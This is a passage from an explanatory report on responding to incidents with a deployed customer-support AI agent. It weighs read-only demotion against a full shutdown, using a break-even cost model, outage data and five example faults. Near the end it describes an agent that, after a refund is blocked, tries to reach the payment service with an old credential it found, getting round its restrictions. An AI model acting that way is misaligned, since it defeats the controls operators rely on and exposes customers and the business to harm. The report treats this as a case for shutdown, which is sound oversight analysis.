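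The practices also cover near-misses, events that did no such damage but could easily have done so. An operator that responds only to losses would ignore signs that an agent may be faulty, such as when the retailer's gateway blocks a $5,000 refund that the agent should never have requested.

Organisations should be able to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly after an incident or near-miss. For the retailer, blocking could mean refusing one refund, containing could mean moving the agent into read-only mode, and terminating could mean switching it off. The retailer needs all three options because it won't know in advance how serious a fault will be.

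NIST also recommends a written policy that sets out the response to each type of incident, and software that enforces it automatically. The retailer's policy might state that the gateway blocks all five write tools if refunds exceed $2,000 in an hour. Staff can debate the figure before an incident, when nobody is under pressure. Organisations should also define how they score an incident's severity. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so the retailer would have to devise its own.

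Another recommendation is to give outsiders a way to report incidents, because the operator may not be the first to notice a fault. Masad's statement about the deleted database began "We saw Jason's post", referring to a customer's public complaint. The retailer's customers are unlikely to report refunds they shouldn't have received, but they may well report a missing refund or a stranger's address, and those reports should go to someone who can demote the agent.

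During an incident, the practices call for organisations to keep and analyse evidence as well as shut down the unwanted activity. Demotion makes evidence harder to keep, because the agent continues to produce new conversations and may update its memory. The retailer should save a copy of the agent's instructions, memory and recent tool calls before changing anything that could overwrite them. Saving the copy should not delay the block on refunds, which takes effect at the gateway and leaves those records intact.

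Organisations should verify and strengthen an agent's containment before it resumes work. For the retailer, this would mean confirming, before restoring even one tool, that the gateway can still block every write tool, that no old credential works, and that the trigger would fire sooner next time. Otherwise, the retailer would have to contain a second fault with the same controls that were too slow the first time.

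## When is reduced service worth more than a full stop?

Reduced service is worth more than a full stop when the requests an agent can still complete are worth more than the expected cost of leaving part of it running. A simple model can compare these two amounts, but the retailer would have to guess most of the inputs. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of reduced service with a full stop on a deployed agent, so the measured costs come from call centres, data centres and ordinary online shops.

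### The case for reduced service

Read-only mode leaves less work for staff than a full stop because the agent can still answer some requests. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive each hour and a staff member needs six minutes for each. After a full stop, staff must handle all of them, which takes 100 people. If the agent can still answer 600 in read-only mode, staff handle the other 400, which takes 40 people.

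Harder questions take longer to answer, which widens the staffing gap between a full stop and read-only mode. Calls to the UK tax authority, HMRC, averaged 13 minutes 48 seconds in 2022–23, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024). If the retailer's calls took that long, it would need 230 people after a full stop and 92 in read-only mode.

Few companies have that many people to spare, and waits can grow quickly when staff can't keep up. Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, HMRC's advisers spent 6% fewer hours on calls, the average call became 21% longer, and the total time callers spent waiting rose from 3.2 million hours to 7.0 million.

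Each request that reaches staff also costs money. ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), based on a survey of 207 US organisations, puts the average inbound call at $7.20. That is 23% more than a web chat, which implies about $5.85 per chat. If staff answered the agent's 600 questions by chat, the retailer would pay about $3,500 an hour.

An abrupt stop can also damage whatever depends on the agent. Wang and colleagues, for example, warn about half-finished trades. But read-only mode would block the remaining trades too, so a trading agent should finish its current task before it loses any permissions.

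Their other example suits read-only mode better. Blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision across a whole trading desk. If that agent mainly reads the traders' positions and displays warnings, it could keep doing so without write tools.

Operators may also be less reluctant to act early if the response is milder. Suppose an alert suggests that the retailer's agent is paying out $8,000 an hour in wrongful refunds, and each request the agent handles saves the retailer $4. A full stop loses 1,000 requests, or $4,000 an hour, so it is worthwhile only if the alert is more than 50% likely to be right. Read-only mode loses 400 requests, or $1,600 an hour, so it is worthwhile if that likelihood is above 20%.

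Wang and colleagues designed one of their monitors to miss some violations rather than halt legitimate work. They consider a wrongful halt the more expensive mistake in many cases, but give no cost figures to support this. Reduced service also carries a risk, because an operator may find it convenient and use it on an agent that should be shut down.

### The case for a full stop

A full stop is easier to verify than read-only mode. Once the agent is off, any message or tool call from it shows that something is wrong. A read-only agent makes about 3,000 legitimate lookups an hour, and a harmful lookup may look just like the rest. After a full stop, the retailer still has to check for scheduled jobs and sub-agents, but it doesn't have to judge whether each answer is sound.

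A full stop also leaves less to go wrong. The AWS engineer Jacob Gabrielson, who argues against fallbacks, gives the example of a program that runs out of memory on a single computer. Developers usually let it crash, because the computer probably has bigger problems by then and the program is in a state they didn't plan for. Gabrielson calls failing fast a good strategy in that situation. An agent that misbehaves for unknown reasons is also in a state nobody planned for.

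Gabrielson does accept that some fallbacks are necessary. When an airport's display boards fail, staff write the flights on whiteboards, which are hard to read and update, and prone to mistakes. The airport uses them anyway because passengers still have to find their gates. A customer who wants to know whether a kettle is dishwasher-safe can usually wait until tomorrow, so the retailer has less reason to accept a poor substitute.

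A full stop also preserves evidence that could become hard to find if a demoted agent handled another 8,000 conversations in an eight-hour shift. But a hard stop of the kind TechTarget describes may erase data held only in the software's working memory, so the retailer should copy that data first if the delay is harmless.

Lastly, a full stop keeps customers from starting a request with an agent that can't finish it. In read-only mode, 400 customers an hour explain their problem to the agent, learn that it can't help and then explain it again to a person. *Voice AI in the Contact Centre*, a trade article, reports that 25% of emails and web chats and 21% of web self-service sessions already end with a member of staff, who often knows little about what the customer has tried.

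Organisations can create a lot of work for themselves in this way. HMRC classed 72% of the calls it received in 2023–24 as "failure demand", which broadly means calls nobody would have needed to make if things had gone right earlier. The figure covers all of HMRC's services, so it doesn't show how many calls a half-working agent would cause.

If the repetition adds two minutes of staff time to each of the 400 handovers, the retailer needs another 13 hours of staff time every hour. At $40 an hour, this costs about $530. The retailer can avoid much of this cost by asking customers at the start whether they want information or an action, and sending those who want an action straight to staff.

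### What outages have cost

In April 2025, after a cyberattack, the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) put its online shop into something like read-only mode. It stopped taking orders through its website and apps but let customers continue to browse (M&S, *Cyber Incident*, 2025). Online sales stopped for 46 days, according to *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026).

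Letting customers browse did not make up for M&S's lost online sales. The Independent's *M&S reveals huge cost of cyber-attack which halted online sales* reports that online home and fashion sales fell by more than 40%. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) lists £131.3 million in costs related to the incident, partly offset by £100 million from insurers. Profit in the clothing and homeware division fell from £478.0 million to £213.4 million, as M&S had to mark down and clear unsold stock.

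These figures show the cost of losing orders and access to internal systems, but not the value of keeping browsing available, because M&S has no comparison with a site that was completely down. Some people presumably looked at a coat online and bought it in a shop.

A read-only support agent can give a larger share of customers what they came for than M&S's website could when customers could browse but not buy. Seeing a coat is of little use to someone who wants to buy it, but the agent can fully answer a customer who asks where a parcel is. The retailer should therefore count the requests the agent can complete in read-only mode, rather than all those it can receive.

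General estimates of outage costs are much too high for a single support agent. Cisco, which sells networking and monitoring products, reports an average cost of $15,000 a minute. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 71% of operators that had suffered a significant outage put the cost of their most damaging one at $100,000 or more. Only 77 people answered that question, and they were describing failures of whole data centres, which may each support hundreds of services. If the retailer used Cisco's figure as the value of its agent's answers, almost any calculation would favour keeping the agent running.

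### The break-even probability

A model of the decision needs four inputs:

- V is the hourly value of the service that demotion keeps.
- C is the extra hourly cost of providing it, such as model fees and monitoring.
- H is the hourly harm if the fault lies in the part of the agent left running.
- q is the probability that it does.

The 400 requests for an action go to staff in either case, so they cancel out. Compared with a full stop, an hour of reduced service gains V, costs C and causes an expected harm of q × H. Demotion is the better choice when

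V − C − qH > 0, which gives q < (V − C) ÷ H

Suppose each of the 600 answers is worth $4, so V is $2,400. The call-centre figures suggest slightly more per answer. A chat with staff costs about $5.85, so if a quarter of the agent's chats end with staff anyway, the agent saves an average of about $4.40 per answer.

Let C be $900. This covers 50 cents in model fees for each of 1,000 requests, plus ten members of staff at $40 an hour who read chats and look for errors. Let H be $20,000, which would be the harm if 20 customers an hour received wrong answers that each cost the retailer $1,000. Then

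(2,400 − 900) ÷ 20,000 = 1,500 ÷ 20,000 = 7.5%

If the retailer is at least 92.5% confident that the fault is confined to the write tools, it should demote the agent. Otherwise, it should switch the agent off. These inputs are illustrative. The required confidence would be 70% if H were $5,000 and 98.5% if H were $100,000.

A more important agent doesn't necessarily have a higher threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring customer-facing agents as high risk and agents used in development or testing as low risk. A customer-facing agent can do more harm, but its answers are also worth more, so the retailer has to estimate both H and V.

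V could fall in future. The analyst firm Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer request, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. If the retailer paid $3 for each of its 600 answers and still had ten people monitoring them, C would rise to $2,200 and the threshold would fall to 1%. The threshold would probably fall by less than this, because Gartner's figure includes the cost of specialist staff, whom the retailer might have to pay even with the agent switched off.

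### How detection changes the threshold

The 7.5% threshold assumes that nobody notices any remaining fault until the disruption is over. In practice, the retailer would be watching the demoted agent and could switch it off.

Suppose the repair takes eight hours. This is a plausible length, since Donnellan and colleagues found that 55% of publicly reported outages were over within 12 hours, although those were failures of IT systems and data centres. Suppose also that staff would catch a remaining fault after one hour and then stop the agent completely. There are two possible outcomes:

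- With probability 1 − q, there is no remaining fault. The retailer gains $1,500 an hour for eight hours, or $12,000.
- With probability q, there is one. The retailer gains $1,500 in the first hour but suffers $20,000 in harm, a net loss of $18,500. After that, the agent is off, as it would have been with a full stop.

Demotion is the better choice when the expected gain is positive:

12,000 × (1 − q) − 18,500 × q > 0

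12,000 > 30,500 × q

q < 39.3%

So the threshold rises from 7.5% to about 39%. For a repair that takes T hours and a fault that staff catch after d hours, the general formula is

q < (V − C)T ÷ [(V − C)(T − d) + Hd]

When d equals T, this reduces to the first formula. With the other inputs unchanged, the time to detection has a large effect.

| Time to catch a remaining fault | Demote if q is below |
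|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 56% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 2 hours | 24% |
| 4 hours | 14% |
| 8 hours (the whole disruption) | 7.5% |

Monitoring can therefore be worth a lot. If q is 30%, cutting detection time from an hour to 30 minutes raises the expected gain from $2,850 to $5,625, so the retailer could spend up to about $480 an hour more on monitoring and still come out ahead.

The assumption of one hour is roughly consistent with ten people reading chats. If each reads 15 an hour, they cover 150 of the 1,000. With 20 wrong answers an hour, 2% of chats contain one, and the chance of seeing at least one in 150 is

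1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

However, readers may not recognise every wrong answer. If they spot only half, the chance of catching the fault within an hour drops to 78%. If a fault affects only one chat in 1,000, the same ten people have a 14% chance of seeing it in any given hour, and would take about seven hours on average to see it.

C should also include the $530 an hour for customers who have to repeat themselves, which lowers the threshold from 39% to about 29%.

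### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is rare but very large losses. H is an average, but a faulty agent may do no harm for hours and then do an enormous amount. Outage costs are similarly uneven. In the Uptime Institute survey, 29% of the operators put the cost of their worst outage below $100,000, while 19% put it above $1 million, and the institute notes that some cost many millions.

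Suppose a remaining fault has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss before anyone catches it. This adds $50,000 to the expected harm, and the threshold falls from 39% to 15%:

12,000 ÷ (30,500 + 50,000) ≈ 15%

Even this may be too high for a small company. A 1% chance of losing $5 million has the same expected value as a certain loss of $50,000, but the first could bankrupt a retailer that would barely notice the second. Such a retailer should set a maximum loss it will risk and choose a full stop whenever read-only mode could lead to a larger loss, whatever q is.

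The model also depends on the repair taking equally long either way, but a demotion can easily last longer than a full stop. Say demotion leads staff to spend 16 hours on a repair that would otherwise have taken eight. For those eight extra hours, people have to handle 400 requests an hour that the agent could have handled in full mode. At $4 each, this costs $12,800, more than the $12,000 that demotion could gain.

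V is also uncertain. The $4 per answer is the value of the staff time the agent saves, so it applies only if staff would otherwise answer. After a sudden full stop, many of the 600 customers might get no reply. An answer is then worth whatever the retailer would lose by not giving it, which could be a $900 sale or nothing.

Finally, the model counts only the retailer's own money. A customer who gives up a refund they are owed because of a wrong answer saves the retailer $40. A retailer that left customers' losses out of H would keep a harmful agent running for too long.

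### Applying the model to five faults

In the table, V − C is still $1,500 an hour and the repair still takes eight hours. The other inputs are again invented, and the retailer should replace them with its own figures.

| Fault | q | H | Time to catch a remaining fault | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty refund tool | 5% | $20,000 | 1 hour | 39% | Reduced service |
| Wrong answers on one topic, which the host now blocks | 20% | $5,000 | 2 hours | 63% | Reduced service |
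| Suspected data leak | 30% | $100,000 | 7 hours | 2% | Full stop, or help pages only |
| Unknown cause | 50% | $20,000 | 2 hours | 24% | Full stop |
| Agent works around restrictions | 50% | $50,000 | 4 hours | 6% | Full stop |

If the payment software sometimes pays a refund twice, the model is not at fault and its answers are probably as good as before. The read tools are unlikely to share the fault, so the retailer should keep the agent running. The retailer may not even need read-only mode, since turning off the refund tool alone would preserve more of the service. AWS has this sort of case in mind when it calls taking the whole agent offline disproportionate.

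The retailer's original problem is less clear-cut, because the tool worked and the agent misread the policy. TechTarget suggests disabling an agent that issues refunds outside policy. The model supports doing so if the misreading is likely to affect other answers and nobody would notice quickly. If the retailer can block questions about refunds, read-only mode is reasonable.

When the agent is giving wrong answers, the fault is certainly in the part left running, so q is 100% and the rule is to compare V − C with H. Read-only mode alone makes sense only if the errors cost less than $1,500 an hour, and few retailers could be sure of that.

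The retailer can do better by having the host answer questions on the affected topic with the written policy. Then q is the chance that the agent is also wrong about something else. The retailer also loses the agent's answers on the blocked topic. If 100 of the 600 answers concern refunds, V falls by $400 an hour and the threshold drops from 63% to 53%, still well above the assumed 20%. If staff then find errors on a second, unrelated topic, they should stop the agent, because the fault evidently extends beyond one subject.

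Almost any real suspicion of a data leak justifies withdrawing the agent's access to customer data, because leaks are disruptive and hard to spot. In Cisco's survey, 71% of technology executives rated having to disclose a data breach publicly as very or prohibitively disruptive, up from 23% in 2024. If one chat in 1,000 shows a customer somebody else's record, the retailer's ten readers would take about seven hours to find an example.

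TechTarget similarly suggests isolating an agent that is leaking data and blocking its queries until someone has dealt with the cause. If 200 of the 600 questions need only the help pages, restoring the agent with access to just those pages would be worth $800 an hour, provided that running and monitoring it costs the retailer less than that. The agent should also start new conversations, since the old ones may still contain personal details.

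If nobody knows why the agent is misbehaving, the retailer has no basis for a low estimate of q. If it assumes the fault is as likely as not to affect the remaining service, q is 50%, which is above the 39% threshold even with detection in an hour. Detection would probably take longer because staff reading the chats don't know what kind of error to look for, and slower detection lowers the threshold.

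A full stop also gives the retailer time to investigate. Switching the agent off for half an hour gives up about $750 in net value, while leaving it on in read-only mode would cause an expected $5,000 in harm at a q of 50%. If the investigation shows that the fault came from the refund tool, q falls to perhaps 5%, and the retailer can restart the agent in read-only mode. If the half-hour passes without an explanation, the retailer has no better estimate of q, and the agent should stay off.

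Demotion can be better than a full stop even when the cause of a fault is unknown. A support agent that answers questions about public opening hours can do so little harm that H may be below $1,500 an hour. In that case, demotion is worth more than a full stop even if the fault is certain to remain.

**An agent that works around restrictions.** Suppose the gateway refuses a refund, and the agent tries to reach the payment service directly with an old credential it found in a document. Demotion relies on restrictions, and this agent has just tried to get around one. The retailer may have missed another route, such as a command line or a second agent that accepts requests. The estimate of H then has to include everything the agent could do in full mode, and possibly more, since the credential may have wider access than the agent's own tools.

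Such an agent may also be harder to catch. If it reaches a system by an unexpected route, its actions there may not appear in the gateway records that staff normally check.

An agent that is switched off can't look for a way around its restrictions. In read-only mode, the same agent would get 1,000 new requests an hour, and 400 of them would be from customers asking for something it isn't allowed to do. Each of those 400 could lead it to look for a workaround.

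In milder cases, an agent that tries to change an order's price after being refused a refund may just be picking the next available tool. If the gateway blocked that call as well, and the records contain no attempt to use anything outside the agent's own tool list, the retailer could treat it as an ordinary fault. But it should keep the agent switched off while it checks this by studying the records and running a copy on test systems.
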